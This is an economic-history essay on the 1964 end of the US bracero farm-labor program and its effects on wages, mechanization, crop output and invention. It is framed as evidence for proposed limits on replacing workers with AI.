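# Do policies that shield workers from substitution work? The end of the bracero program and what it predicts for limits on AI

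## The bracero program and the decision to end it, 1942–1964

Governments sometimes try to help workers by denying employers a substitute for them. The United States did this at the end of 1964, when it stopped admitting Mexican seasonal farm workers, called braceros, in order to raise pay and employment for farm workers already living in the country. Economists have since measured what happened to pay and jobs, which makes the episode one of the few large tests of such a policy. Unions and legislators now use the same reasoning when they propose limits on replacing workers with artificial intelligence (AI).

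The word *bracero* comes from the Spanish for arm and roughly means "field hand". From 1942 to 1964, agreements between the United States and Mexico let American employers, nearly all of them farmers after the Second World War, hire Mexican workers on short contracts. Washington hoped that ending the program would help domestic farm workers, meaning hired hands who lived in the United States, wherever they were born. Farm statistics of the time do not separate the native-born. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017), the best-known study of the episode, calls the end of the program "bracero exclusion" and found no detectable gain from it in domestic workers' wages or employment.

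### How the program worked

Growers in the Southwest had complained of labor shortages well before Pearl Harbor, and officials had mostly dismissed the complaints as habit. Then the draft and the defense factories drew workers off the land, and the US government turned to Mexico. Mexican officials suspected that the growers wanted cheap labor, and they obtained guarantees in return for their consent. *Prospects for a Bilateral Immigration Agreement with Mexico* (Bickerton 2001) describes the terms. Under the agreement that took effect on 4 August 1942, a bracero would earn at least as much as American workers doing similar work, and never less than 30 cents an hour. The contract also covered his transport, living expenses and return home, and paid him $3 a day if he was without work for more than a quarter of its term. Texas at first got no braceros, because of its record of discrimination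 against Mexicans. American farm workers had no comparable guarantees, and senators were still arguing about the difference twenty years later.

The wartime program stayed small, at about 62,000 workers in 1944, and lapsed at the end of 1947. For the next few years growers contracted with Mexican workers directly, under looser agreements. Many hired workers without contracts. According to the Wilson Center's *Mexican Braceros and US Farm Workers*, the authorities made ten apprehensions of unauthorized Mexicans in 1947 for every bracero they admitted.

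The Korean War tightened the labor market again and gave Mexico the leverage to insist that the US government guarantee the contracts. Congress passed Public Law 78 in July 1951, and most braceros came to the United States under it. The law let growers hire braceros only where the Secretary of Labor certified that the area was short of domestic workers, that braceros would not worsen the pay and conditions of domestic workers in similar jobs, and that the grower had tried to hire domestic workers on comparable terms. The grower had to pay each bracero the "prevailing wage" (the going rate for that task in that area) or a stipulated minimum, whichever was higher, and also cover travel and lodging. Contracts typically ran from six weeks to six months.

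Admissions climbed from 192,000 in 1951 to a peak of 445,197 in 1956. They totaled between 4.5 and 5 million over the life of the program, according to the American Social History Project's *Background Information about the Bracero Program*. A worker who came back every summer was counted each time, according to the Wilson Center's *Hired Farm Work Force Reports, 1945-87*, so the number of different people was closer to 1.5 or 2 million. The number at work on any one day was also lower than the yearly count. It reached 275,000 in October 1959 and only 106,000 at the height of the 1962 season.

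The often-repeated claim that the United States shut out almost half a million braceros is based on the program's size at its mid-1950s peak. The annual inflow had fallen to about 200,000 by 1964, and it was about 20,000 in 1965. Both figures, which Clemens and colleagues quote from a law professor writing in 1966, seem to include a small number of farm workers from other countries. More than half of the decline from the peak came before the program legally ended.

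Farms' reliance on braceros varied widely by state and crop. In October 1959, half of all braceros at work were in Texas, most of them picking cotton. By September 1962, two thirds were in California, working in the fruit and vegetable harvests. In the late 1950s, they had made up more than half of the workers harvesting asparagus, lemons, lettuce and tomatoes there. According to Shmuel San's *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (2021), braceros made up about 11 percent of all seasonal farm labor in 1964, but the foreign share ranged from 55 percent in lettuce to 2 percent in tobacco. Economists call this share exposure. In the most exposed states, excluding braceros removed roughly a third of hired seasonal workers, while many other states had no braceros.

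### The case for ending it

The AFL-CIO, the national federation of labor unions, led the opposition to the bracero program, and church leaders and social reform groups joined it during the 1950s. Their argument depends on two economic concepts, substitutes and labor demand. A substitute is anything an employer can use in place of a given worker. Braceros and picking machines were both substitutes for a Texan who picked cotton. Labor demand is the amount of labor that employers want at each wage. A melon grower might want twenty pickers at 70 cents an hour but only fifteen at a dollar, leaving the thinnest rows unpicked.

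Critics of the bracero program argued that without braceros, growers who still wanted pickers would have to compete for domestic workers by raising pay, and that higher pay would draw more local people into the fields. They considered this almost self-evident. A Berkeley sociologist told Congress that its vote to renew the program amounted to repealing supply and demand, and that it might as well try to repeal gravity.

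Critics objected more specifically to how Public Law 78 defined a shortage. Senators Hart of Michigan and McCarthy of Minnesota explained the problem in a September 1961 Senate debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *McCarthy Amendment on Mexican Farm Laborers* (1961). If a grower offered a wage too low to attract local workers, the Secretary of Labor would certify a shortage at the prevailing wage, and braceros would arrive at that wage and keep it in place. A shortage that would ordinarily have raised pay instead brought in more workers at the old rate. Senator Neuberger of Oregon cited Labor Department findings that farm pay in some counties was 30 to 50 cents an hour, and put into the record a *Washington Post* editorial arguing that the braceros' 50-cent minimum had become a ceiling for Americans. McCarthy's amendment would have ended this cycle by requiring anyone who wanted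 braceros to offer at least 90 percent of the average farm wage in the state or the nation.

The critics' main evidence that braceros had held wages down came from a commission. Labor Secretary James Mitchell, who had spent the late 1950s tightening the program's rules on housing and wages, appointed four consultants in 1959 to judge whether the program harmed domestic workers. They concluded that it did. Clemens and colleagues reread the consultants' report and found that nearly all of it concerned other matters, such as how hard it was to establish a prevailing wage and how some employers failed to pay it. Its direct evidence on domestic workers' pay is one short passage. The consultants wrote that farm wages nationally had risen 14 percent between 1953 and 1958, while domestic workers' pay had stayed flat or fallen in three fifths of the cases they examined in areas with braceros.

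That is at least the right sort of comparison, since it sets places with braceros against the country as a whole. But the consultants did not name the areas, say how many there were or publish the wage figures, so nobody could check the result. They also did not use the farm wage series that the Department of Agriculture had published for years. Clemens and colleagues doubt that the panel was impartial. Mitchell, who picked the members, already wanted to restrict the program, and the only member with research training, the psychologist Rufus von KleinSmid, had belonged to a eugenics society whose officers opposed Mexican immigration on racial grounds. His background is a reason for suspicion, but without the data the result could not be relied on, whoever had sat on the panel.

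President John F. Kennedy nonetheless relied on this finding when he signed a two-year renewal of the program, with evident reluctance, on 4 October 1961. Kennedy (1961) said in *Statement by the President Upon Signing Bill Governing Recruitment* that studies had "clearly established" that the program was harming the wages, working conditions and job opportunities of American farm workers, and that the people it hurt most were already at the bottom of the economic scale. He gave two reasons for signing anyway: some areas would still need Mexican workers the next year, and a sudden cutoff would do serious damage in Mexico. He also promised that the Secretary of Labor would use every power the existing law gave him to protect domestic workers, a promise that turned out to matter more than the renewal.

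### The growers' case

The growers' allies made their case at length in the House on 29 May 1963 (Congressional Record 1963). Representative Sisk of California said a peach had to be picked within about twelve hours of reaching the right stage, and a melon within a day. Without a crew available at short notice, he argued, the fruit would rot and shoppers would pay more. He said Americans generally refused "stoop labor", the work of picking low crops bent double. Representative Foreman of Texas reported that growers in his part of the state had offered $1.25 an hour and still could not find workers.

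Henry Gonzalez, who represented San Antonio, disagreed. He said migrant workers from his district traveled as far as Oregon and Minnesota every year to harvest crops because the pay was better there than in west Texas. They refused stoop labor, he said, only when it was "for stoop wages".

Sisk also denied that braceros were cheap. He argued that with travel, housing and insurance added to the wage, they cost a farmer more than domestic workers would, if he could get any. If Sisk was right, growers must have valued something besides the hourly rate, most likely certainty. One supporter of the bill pointed out that a tomato grower has to know before he plants whether he will have workers at harvest.

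Growers also predicted that farmers would change their crop mix, meaning which crops they grow and on how much land, if the braceros disappeared. Representative Smith of California said labor made up 50 to 70 percent of the cost of producing many fruits and vegetables. If that cost rose sharply, the argument went, farmers would switch to crops that needed fewer workers, such as from lettuce to grain, and the pickers would lose their jobs. Poage of Texas added that no grower can pay more to harvest a crop than it will sell for, so farm wages could not rise much unless farm prices did.

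The other part concerned mechanization. Cotton was the obvious example in 1963. Machines had harvested 34 percent of the American crop in 1959 and 59 percent in 1961, according to Smith, and between 1961 and 1962 the number of braceros in Texas, New Mexico and Arkansas fell from 151,720 to 40,636. A workable tomato harvester was only just arriving. Poage warned that ending the program would speed up mechanization and said it "will not put one American to work".

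Jeffery Cohelan, a California Democrat and a leading opponent of the program, acknowledged in the House that ending it might lead growers to replace workers with machines. Without braceros, he said, the few growers who used them, less than 1 percent of American farmers by his count, would find ways to attract domestic workers "or they would mechanize". He considered either outcome better than putting off the inevitable. That may well be true for someone who wanted to end an exploitative system. But the two outcomes were very different for a domestic lettuce picker who hoped to earn more, because a grower who bought a machine had no reason to bid for pickers. Whether ending the program would raise domestic workers' wages depended on how many growers would mechanize instead of hiring them, and hardly anyone in the debate tried to find out.

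### What either side could prove

Both sides cited statistics, but these were limited in what they could establish. In his 1971 history of the program, the political scientist Richard Craig described opponents producing figures to show that braceros had hurt domestic workers, and supporters producing equally elaborate ones to show that braceros had, if anything, helped them.

Critics of the bracero program favored two statistics. Farm wages fell from 47 percent of industrial wages in 1945 to 36 percent in 1959, according to testimony to a House subcommittee that Hazelton (2017) cites in *Farmworker Advocacy through Guestworker Policy*. But that ratio covers the whole country, including states that had no braceros. Neuberger observed that between 1951 and 1960 the yearly number of braceros grew by about 124,000 while the number of hired farm workers fell by 367,000. Braceros may have displaced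 other workers, but machines or better jobs in town could have produced the same two figures.

The growers' best statistic had the same weakness. Smith pointed out that Florida, Connecticut and California, which used more imported labor than their neighbors, also paid the highest farm wages in their regions, and he asked how foreign workers could be depressing pay there. But the imported workers in Florida and Connecticut came from the Caribbean under another program. Employers also have the strongest motive to look abroad where wages are high. A comparison of wage levels at a single date therefore cannot show whether California's pay would have been higher without braceros.

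Researchers could have run a better test by checking whether pay grew more slowly over several years in states with many braceros than in states with few. The Department of Agriculture published the wages. The government published how many braceros worked in each state, though in scattered reports that Clemens and colleagues had to track down in archives half a century later. Mamer, a University of California specialist in farm labor, remarked in 1961 that nobody had produced systematic evidence of large effects on the labor market. Congress was deciding the matter largely on anecdote and a general belief about supply and demand.

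### How the program ended

Supporters of the program had been losing ground for several years. In 1960 they could win only a six-month extension, to the end of 1961. In 1961 the Kennedy administration asked Congress to let the Secretary of Labor cap the number of braceros on each farm, to make growers offer Americans the same contract terms, to bar braceros from operating machinery, and to require growers who used braceros to pay at least the state or national average farm wage, whichever was lower. Congress left out the more important of these safeguards and extended the program to the end of 1963.

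The Labor Department then imposed by regulation most of what Congress had declined to enact. From March 1962, growers had to offer braceros at least the statewide average farm wage, which was considerably more than growers in some regions had been paying. The rule made braceros far less attractive to hire, and Clemens and colleagues date the start of bracero exclusion to it.

In the cotton figures he gave the House, Smith attributed the 73 percent fall in braceros across Texas, New Mexico and Arkansas between 1961 and 1962 to machines. But the wage rule came into force in the same interval and would also have reduced the number of braceros. Cotton growers had certainly been buying machines before the rule, since mechanization had already risen from 34 to 59 percent by 1961. It is hard to say how much of the 1962 fall each cause explains, and any estimate of what exclusion did to farming has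 to account for the shift to machines that was already under way.

In May 1963 the House considered a bill to extend the program for two more years. Two of the bill's supporters wanted the program to end soon: Smith said he did not intend to support another renewal, and Sisk thought a couple more years would be about enough. The bill failed. On 15 August the Senate approved an extension that included a requirement, added by a margin of one vote, that growers give American migrant workers the same protection that braceros had. On 31 October the House passed a one-year extension without that requirement. McCarthy protested on the Senate floor that the requirement's opponents now meant to accept the House text and skip the conference between the two chambers. The House version prevailed, and the program ran for one more season before expiring on 31 December 1964.

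After the bracero program ended, a separate and much smaller program continued to bring in Caribbean farm workers on temporary visas, as Vialet recounts in *The West Indies (BWI) Temporary Alien Labor Program*. But growers in Texas, Arizona and California had lost nearly all of their legal supply of Mexican contract workers.

In 1965, the economists Jones and Christian predicted that any wage gain from ending the program would be "almost completely nullified by an accompanying intensification of mechanization". William E. Martin, an agricultural economist, argued in 1966 that growers were replacing Mexican workers with capital so quickly that their exclusion would bring domestic farm workers no lasting benefit. Neither forecast was based on measurements of the effects of exclusion, and both contradicted the Labor Department, which was already reporting success.

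## How growers responded after 1964: machines, inventions and abandoned crops

The forecast that growers would replace braceros with machines came true fastest in canning tomatoes, the crop that employed the most braceros. At the peak of the 1964 harvest, about 38,000 braceros picked California's canning tomatoes, making up 89 percent of the harvest workers. Six years later, machines harvested the whole crop. Most other crops that relied on braceros had no such machine, and their growers raised less, reorganized their crews or stopped growing the crop.

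Economists distinguish adoption of an existing machine from invention of a new one. They call either one induced technical change when scarcer or more expensive labor causes it. The tomato harvester is mostly a case of adoption, because its inventors had nearly finished it before the program ended.

### The tomato harvester

Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at the University of California, Davis, began work on a tomato that machines could harvest during the Second World War, when labor was short. Crews picked only the ripe tomatoes on each pass, going through each field three to six times. A machine that pulls up the plant can harvest it only once, so Hanna needed fruit that ripened all at once and could survive shaking. According to *History of Mechanized Harvesting of Processing Tomatoes in California* (Miyao and Hartsough, 2010), he selected for vines that stop growing at a certain size, set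 their fruit at about the same time and bear tomatoes tough enough to resist bruising.

*Mechanization and Mexican Labor in California Agriculture* (Runsten and LeVeen, 1981) describes in detail what happened next. In 1949, Hanna showed his progress to the university's agricultural engineers, who designed a harvester. They concluded that the plant still had to change far more, so breeding took most of the next ten years. Growers were not very interested because they had plenty of braceros, and their association gave Hanna small grants, such as $1,000 in 1956. When debate in Congress made it clear in 1959 that the bracero program might end, the association paid for a crash program, and the engineers had a prototype in the field that year. According to *Invention & Technology*, engineers at Michigan State University had started on their own harvester in 1957.

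The early machine cut the plants at soil level, lifted them and shook off the fruit. Twelve workers rode on it and threw out green tomatoes and clods of dirt. According to the magazine Choices, the work took 2.9 hours per ton, 60 percent less than picking by hand, so each worker would have harvested two and a half times as much. Clemens and colleagues rely on a 1967 estimate that output per worker roughly doubled. Despite this large saving in labor, machines harvested only 1.3 percent of California's canning tomatoes in 1963.

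Growers had several reasons to delay buying the harvester. Wages for tomato pickers had barely changed during the 1950s, so rising labor costs were not pushing growers to mechanize. The machine also wasted fruit, because Hanna's tomatoes were still too soft and ripened too unevenly, a problem that breeders did not solve until after 1970. Most farms were also too small for the machine. A grower needed about 100 acres to keep one busy for a season, and 65 percent of California's canning tomato growers planted less than that in 1964.

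Runsten and LeVeen think the canneries mattered even more. Growers sold almost all their tomatoes under contracts that specified which seed to plant, so they needed the cannery's consent to switch to a tomato bred for machine harvesting. A cannery that accepted machine-harvested fruit had to handle bulk containers, wash and sort more, and run at different hours. Most of the big canners gave the project little encouragement while braceros were available. After the program ended, some canners bought harvesters and leased them to their growers, and others looked for larger growers who would buy their own.

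Runsten and LeVeen's figures for California show how quickly the change then came:

| Year | Share of crop harvested by machine (%) | Crop (thousand tons) | Harvest work (thousand worker-weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.5 | 2,319 | 367 |
| 1962 | 1.3 | 3,225 | 403 |
| 1963 | 1.3 | 2,464 | 309 |
| 1964 | 3.5 | 3,003 | 379 |
| 1965 | 20 | 2,468 | 267 |
| 1966 | 70 | 3,136 | 289 |
| 1967 | 80 | 3,193 | 248 |
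| 1968 | 92 | 4,904 | 293 |
| 1969 | 98 | 3,373 | 182 |
| 1970 | 100 | 3,363 | 155 |

The 1964 and 1966 tomato crops were about the same size, but the 1966 harvest took 24 percent less work. By 1970 growers were harvesting 12 percent more tomatoes than in 1964 with 59 percent less work.

In 1965, the first season without the program, the tomato crop was 18 percent smaller than the year before, even though the government let in some Mexican contract workers as a transitional measure. The price that growers received rose from $25.40 a ton to $35.40. Pay for tomato harvest workers rose 26 percent, compared with about 4 percent for farm workers nationally. One crop's pay in one year is weak evidence about overall farm wages, but it helps explain why growers hurried to buy harvesters. They bought 512 in 1966 alone, according to Soundings' *Revolution in the Tomato Industry*.

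Tomato growers faced other pressures besides the loss of the braceros. Strikes had reached the tomato fields in 1960 and 1961, farm workers were organizing a union, and growers feared that canneries would move to Mexico. Some of these pressures also depended on the program, because growers had used braceros to break strikes. The harvester would probably have spread eventually anyway. California studies that Runsten and LeVeen cite found that it saved $5.41 to $7.47 a ton after counting the cost of the machine, and breeders kept improving the tomato. Excluding the braceros probably brought adoption forward by some years, but we cannot tell how many from California's record alone.

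### Ohio as a comparison

Clemens and colleagues compare California with Ohio, the only other state with a yearly record of how much of the tomato harvest was mechanized. Ohio had at most 74 braceros in 1956, at most 64 in 1957, and none in any other year. Its growers could buy the same kind of machine, but they did not suddenly mechanize after 1964. Harvesters first appeared in Ohio fields in 1968 (Schurle and Erven 1979, *The Return-Risk Tradeoffs Associated with Processing Tomato Production in Northwestern Ohio*). They harvested 9.7 percent of the state's tomato acreage in 1971 and just over 16 percent in 1976, six years after California reached 100 percent.

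This fits the idea that exclusion drove adoption in California, but Ohio differed from California in more than its lack of braceros. Schurle and Erven estimated that, at equal yields, an Ohio grower could expect to net $561 an acre with a machine and $303 with hand pickers. But returns from machine harvesting also varied more from year to year, since a wet spell could keep the machine out of the field and ruin the crop, whereas California growers irrigated and harvested in dry weather. Ohio growers could also still find enough migrant workers, and many grew cucumbers to keep them busy just before the tomato harvest.

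Weather could therefore explain much of the gap between the two states, but not the timing within California, where the climate was the same in 1963 as in 1966. The jump from 3.5 to 70 percent in two seasons is thus stronger evidence than the contrast with Ohio. Ohio does show that a machine that works and pays better on average can still spread slowly when growers have enough workers. The same response to a loss of workers also occurred there later. Runsten and LeVeen report that when workers struck the farms supplying one large Ohio processor in the 1970s, the processor altered its plant to take machine-picked tomatoes and used its contracts to make growers switch.

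### Cotton and sugar beets

Clemens and colleagues also present evidence, which they describe as only suggestive, on cotton harvesting and on preparing fields for sugar beets. Cotton growers had largely switched to machines before the program ended. According to Department of Agriculture figures reproduced by Runsten and LeVeen, machines harvested 59 percent of American cotton in 1961, 70 percent in 1962, 78 percent in 1964 and 89 percent in 1966. The jump in 1962 coincided with the new wage rule for braceros. There was no comparable jump after 1964, and cotton growers had few braceros left to lose by then. The number of foreign workers in cotton at the yearly peak fell from 187,100 in 1959 to 14,300 in 1964, when they were 5 percent of the cotton workforce.

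The mechanization of cotton may have caused the end of the program. Runsten and LeVeen favor Hawley's earlier explanation that Texas growers had no reason to defend the program once they had mechanical pickers, and that California's fruit and vegetable growers could not save it alone. If that were true everywhere, it would be wrong to treat exclusion as the cause of mechanization. Clemens and colleagues checked the explanation against votes in Congress and found that the sharp fall in support in 1963 came only from members whose states did not rely on braceros. Members from the states with the most braceros backed the program to the end. Texas may be a partial exception, since Runsten and LeVeen note that its senators voted against an extension. But the explanation does not fit tomatoes, because California growers had hardly any harvesters when Congress voted and fought to keep their braceros.

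Sugar beet growers had mechanized the harvest, in California by the end of the Second World War and nationwide by 1958, but workers still thinned the seedlings by hand each spring. In 1963 about half of the people thinning beets in California were braceros. Growers could reduce this work with precision planters and with a seed, perfected in 1956, that produced a single sprout. Yet in 1976 workers still did 40 percent of the thinning and 90 percent of the hoeing by hand. Runsten and LeVeen attribute this to the unauthorized Mexican workers who arrived in large numbers during the 1960s and were easy to hire in spring, when few other crops needed them. If they are right, growers turned to machines when workers were scarce and lost interest when workers came back.

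### Crops without a machine

Clemens and colleagues tracked the physical output of nine crops, state by state, from 1960 to 1970 to find out what happened to crops that growers could not mechanize. They set each state's 1964 output of each crop to 100 so that they could compare large and small producers on the same scale. If a state harvested 500,000 tons of lettuce in 1964 and 400,000 tons in 1967, its index for 1967 is 80.

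They then ran an event study, a method that estimates a separate effect for each year before and after a policy change. For each year, they estimated how the change in the index since 1964 varied with braceros' share of a state's seasonal farm workers in 1955. The method removes changes common to all states. An estimate of −100 for 1966 would mean that, between 1964 and 1966, a state where braceros had been 30 percent of seasonal workers lost 30 index points relative to a state that had none.

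In tomatoes and cotton, output in the exposed states dipped modestly after exclusion and soon recovered. The dip in tomatoes makes sense because the harvester was too rough for tomatoes eaten fresh. The decline in sugar beets was larger and lasted longer. Growers of the other six crops (asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery, pickling cucumbers and citrus) had no comparable machine. In five of the six, output in the exposed states fell substantially relative to other states and stayed down. Clemens and colleagues plot all six but do not name the exception in their text.

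A model in which growers choose between a hand method and a machine method predicts this pattern. In the model, growers with a machine available adopt it and keep producing, while growers without one cut back. The evidence that growers cut back for lack of a machine is less direct than the evidence for tomatoes, because the event study measures output, not growers' reasons. Other factors, including new foreign competitors, also affected these crops during the 1960s.

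The declines are also relative to states that never had braceros, so a state could grow more lettuce and still show a decline. Runsten and LeVeen compare California's output in 1963 and 1976. Asparagus fell by 49 percent, but lettuce rose by 59 percent, celery by 46 percent and strawberries by 84 percent. These increases and the event study's declines can both be true, partly because the event study stops in 1970. But growers did not abandon all of these crops.

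White asparagus is the clearest case of a crop that growers abandoned. Workers cut each spear 8 to 10 inches below the surface, and the cannery must peel it. An experimental harvester from 1951 had never been worth using while braceros were available. University engineers revived it in 1964 and tested it for two years, but growers never adopted it. Recommended piece rates for cutting white asparagus rose about 20 percent in 1965 and another 25 percent in 1966. American canners packed 65 million pounds of white asparagus in 1964, 31 million in 1965 and 6 million in 1970. Del Monte, the main producer, moved its white asparagus operations to Mexico.

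Competition from Taiwan, as well as the exclusion of braceros, contributed to the decline of California's white asparagus. Taiwan began growing and canning white asparagus for export in 1963. Between 1964 and 1971, the United States' share of West Germany's canned asparagus imports fell from 76 percent to less than 1 percent, while Taiwan's rose from 1 percent to 95 percent. Runsten and LeVeen suggest that without this competition, California might have mechanized white asparagus within a few years, as it did tomatoes. Nobody can test that, but the example shows that production of a crop can move abroad before engineers finish developing a machine that might have kept it in the country.

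Strawberry growers stayed in business without a machine. California's crop fell 22 percent in 1965 and did not pass its 1964 level until 1968. Growers replaced the hourly wage they had paid braceros with piece rates that let skilled pickers earn over $2 an hour, about twice a bracero's pay. Work in the strawberry fields fell from an average of 4,563 worker-years in 1961–1964 to 2,695 in 1965, partly because the crop was smaller. Larger growers later went back to sharecropping. They divided land into plots of three to five acres among families, most of them former farm workers, who hired their own pickers and split the revenue with the landowner. This also shielded the landowner from the farm workers' union.

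Engineers built a lettuce harvester, and a company had a test model in the field by late 1964. But it needed a complicated sensor to find the mature heads, broke down often, and could not trim the lettuce, which hand cutters did as they worked. Growers found it cheaper to keep some of their old workers on immigrant visas, or "green cards", which a Mexican citizen with a job offer from an American employer could get fairly easily in the early 1960s. They sponsored the braceros they considered most reliable. Senator George Murphy of California put the increase in green-card workers between 1964 and 1965 at 35,000. The green-card crews were stable and experienced. By 1976 the lettuce harvest took 56 percent less hand labor per unit of output than in 1963, even though growers still did not use the machine.

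Lemon growers also reorganized the work. One growers' association in southern California employed 8,517 pickers in 1965, for an average of 17 days each. In 1972 it employed 3,335 pickers for 55 days each, and they picked 60 percent more fruit. The association spread the harvest over more of the year, trained pickers to prune trees in the off season, and offered health insurance and paid vacations. The loss of the braceros may well have led to better work for the people who kept these jobs, but there were many fewer of them, and their pay only kept pace with pay in other California crops.

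Other growers bought equipment to move crops rather than pick them. Some replaced the 50-to-60-pound boxes that workers carried by hand with 1,000-pound bins that forklifts could move, according to the Center for Immigration Studies (2024), which favors lower immigration. Forklifts were not new, but they eliminated jobs, as the tomato harvester did.

Some crops that had no machine in 1964 had one a few years later. A 1970 study by J. D. Mason, summarized in Working Immigrants' *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response*, found that Michigan growers planted fewer pickling cucumbers in 1965 and 1966 and then more in 1967, as mechanical harvesters spread. If excluding braceros led engineers to invent new machines, as well as leading growers to buy them, growers' options would keep widening for years.

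### Did exclusion cause inventions?

San tested this with patents in a study published in the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* in 2023. The study covers 16 crops that used at least 4,000 person-months of foreign labor in 1964. The government did not publish exact bracero figures by crop, so San used each crop's foreign share of seasonal labor instead. This is a good substitute because 94.5 percent of the foreign farm workers admitted between 1948 and 1964 were Mexican.

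San then matched inventions to crops. A program searched the full text of every American patent for harvesting and mowing equipment from 1948 to 1985 for the names of the 16 crops. If a patent mentioned more than one crop, San assigned it to the one that came first in the text. Each invention was dated by its patent application. San gives the total as 2,563 patents, though the counts for the individual crops add up to 2,463. Four other ways of matching patents to crops gave similar results.

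The method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in more exposed crops with the change in less exposed ones. In San's version, the expected number of patents for a crop in a given year follows this equation:

ln(expected patents) = β × (foreign share × after) + crop effect + year effect

Here "after" is 0 through 1964 and 1 from 1965 on. The crop effect accounts for lasting differences between crops, such as inventors always having patented more cotton machines than celery machines. The year effect accounts for anything that raised or lowered patenting in all 16 crops at once. The coefficient β measures how much more patenting grew after 1964 in crops that had relied more on foreign workers.

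San estimated β at 3.26, so one more percentage point of foreign share went with about 3.3 percent more patents after exclusion. San also calculated the effect of a one standard deviation difference in foreign share, a measure of how widely the crops differ, which is 16.4 percentage points. A crop that was more exposed by that amount had 70.7 percent more patents (e^(3.258 × 0.164) ≈ 1.707), or 2.87 more a year based on the pre-1965 average of 4.06 per crop. When San weighted patents by how often later patents cited them, a rough measure of importance, the effect of one percentage point fell to 2.3 percent.

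The effect on patenting appeared almost immediately after 1964, peaked three to four years later and lasted for at least 15 years. San reads this as evidence that exclusion both sped up existing projects and prompted new ones. A new harvester takes more than a few months to design and patent, so some of the early inventions must have been nearly ready, as the tomato harvester was. If exclusion had only sped those up, patenting would have fallen back once inventors ran out of existing ideas. It did not, which suggests that they took up projects they would not otherwise have started. There was no sign that patenting was already rising faster for the more exposed crops before 1965.

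The main risk in this comparison is that crops with many braceros may have differed in some other way that affected later invention. For example, inventors might have developed machines for crops that needed a lot of labor per acre whatever Congress did. San found no significant link between a crop's foreign share and its labor needs, yields or market size. San also used patents that mention two crops to measure how technically similar the crops are. A crop's foreign share was almost unrelated to the foreign shares of similar crops, and the estimate stayed at 3.6 percent after accounting for this similarity.

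San also used instrumental variables, which are factors that affected how many braceros a crop used but should not otherwise have affected the pace of invention after 1964. The two instruments were the average distance from the Mexican border of the counties that grew the crop and the Mexican share of those counties' population in 1940. When San used only the differences in foreign share predicted by distance, one more percentage point was associated with 4.9 percent more patents. The population instrument gave a less certain estimate of 3.0 percent, and the two together gave 4.5 percent. The simple estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

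These instruments would give misleading results only if something else changed after 1964 for crops grown near Mexico. The obvious candidate is public research on mechanization in California, but Runsten and LeVeen argue that the end of the bracero program increased the pressure for that research. If so, the research was one of the ways exclusion had its effects, not a rival explanation.

San also grouped farm tasks by the kind of patent that covers them, and used a 1963 California report for the hours each task took. On average, harvesting took half of all labor hours, cultivating 26 percent and working the soil 15 percent. Braceros mostly harvested, so their departure should have mattered most for harvesting machines. Each additional percentage point of foreign share was associated with 3.1 percent more harvesting patents, 0.9 percent more cultivating patents and 0.5 percent fewer soil-working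 patents, though the last estimate was not distinguishable from zero.

San concludes that scarce labor mainly encourages labor-saving inventions. This assumes that inventors try hardest to save labor on the tasks that use the most of it. San could not check each patent's purpose, because patents often do not mention it. A 1973 patent for a grape harvester, for example, never uses the words "labor", "work" or "replace". The comparison is useful even without the assumption about inventors, because rising demand for lettuce, say, would have encouraged better plows as well as better harvesters, and soil-working inventions did not increase.

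San's estimates all compare crops with one another, so they cannot show that exclusion increased the total amount of invention. The 16 crops had 1,103 harvesting patents in the 17 years through 1964 and 1,360 in the next 21 years, or about 65 a year in both periods. The totals for cotton and potatoes fell by about half, while those for tomatoes and citrus nearly quadrupled. Exclusion may have led to additional inventions, or it may have led the same inventors to work on tomatoes instead of cotton. The difference hardly matters to a tomato picker, but it matters for any claim that scarce labor speeds up technology in general.

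The estimate also covers only 16 crops, so a few unusual ones can make a large difference. Some of the most exposed crops had very few patents. Lettuce, for example, went from 9 to 16. Grapes had the largest increase, from 13 to 124, although only 3 percent of grape workers were foreign. A shortage of workers may have been the reason there too. Workers had come to California's Central Valley early for the cotton harvest and picked grapes while they waited. Runsten and LeVeen explain that fewer of these workers came once cotton growers bought machines, and engineers immediately started developing a grape harvester. San's measure of exposure misses this effect, so exclusion and mechanization probably encouraged more invention than the estimate captures.

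### Who bore the cost

The braceros were the most directly harmed. In tomatoes alone, machines took over harvest work that had employed tens of thousands of them every fall, so those jobs were no longer there for them to return to.

Farm owners lost as well. San measured this with county farmland values from the agricultural census between 1950 and 1982, because the value of farmland reflects the profit that buyers expect from it. San calculated each county's exposure from the crops it grew and the foreign share of labor in each crop. After 1964, land values in the more exposed counties fell relative to other counties and did not recover. Land values did not fall this way in counties that grew the same crops in states that had not had braceros, so falling demand for those crops was probably not the cause.

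San's result is evidence against the idea, held by some economists, that losing cheap labor might help growers in the end by forcing them to buy machines they should have bought anyway. The new machines made up for only part of the loss of the braceros, so fighting for the program had been in growers' own interest. Runsten and LeVeen describe California agriculture as continuing to prosper after 1964, with output of its labor-intensive crops up by half between 1963 and 1976. But growers could harvest more and still earn less from each acre than they would have with braceros.

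San combines this with the finding by Clemens and colleagues that domestic workers gained nothing, and concludes that exclusion harmed farm owners and helped no one on the farm. San does not count gains elsewhere, such as cheaper food or inventions useful in other industries. Tomato prices suggest these gains could be large. The price growers received jumped in 1965 but fell to $25.20 a ton by 1970, slightly less than in 1964 even before adjusting for inflation.

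Some growers lost more than others. Most California tomato farms were too small for the first harvesters, and later models needed even more land. New production went to large, recently irrigated farms in the southern part of the Central Valley. Schurle and Erven report that California's share of the nation's canning tomatoes rose from 56 percent in 1965 to about 78 percent in 1976, mostly at the expense of growers in the East and in states with small tomato industries. So the policy also hurt growers who had never hired a bracero, and the people who picked for them.

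The workforce for the California tomato harvest fell from about 50,000 in 1964 to 18,000 in 1972 as growers switched to machines. Domestic pickers would have had the most to gain from exclusion if growers had kept harvesting by hand. About 80 percent of the new workers were women, who stood on the machines and sorted fruit as it went by on a belt. Growers paid them 15 to 25 cents an hour less than pickers. The displaced pickers had no union and received no compensation, as Schmitz and Seckler (1970) point out in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*.

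In 1974 the United Farm Workers led strikes at the height of the tomato harvest and won the sorters a raise of 50 cents an hour. Growers responded by buying electronic sorters, which use a light sensor to reject green fruit. These machines handled 19 percent of California's canning tomatoes in 1976 and nearly all of them by 1981, and they eliminated an estimated 12,000 to 14,000 jobs.

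## The dispute over the machines themselves, 1969–1989

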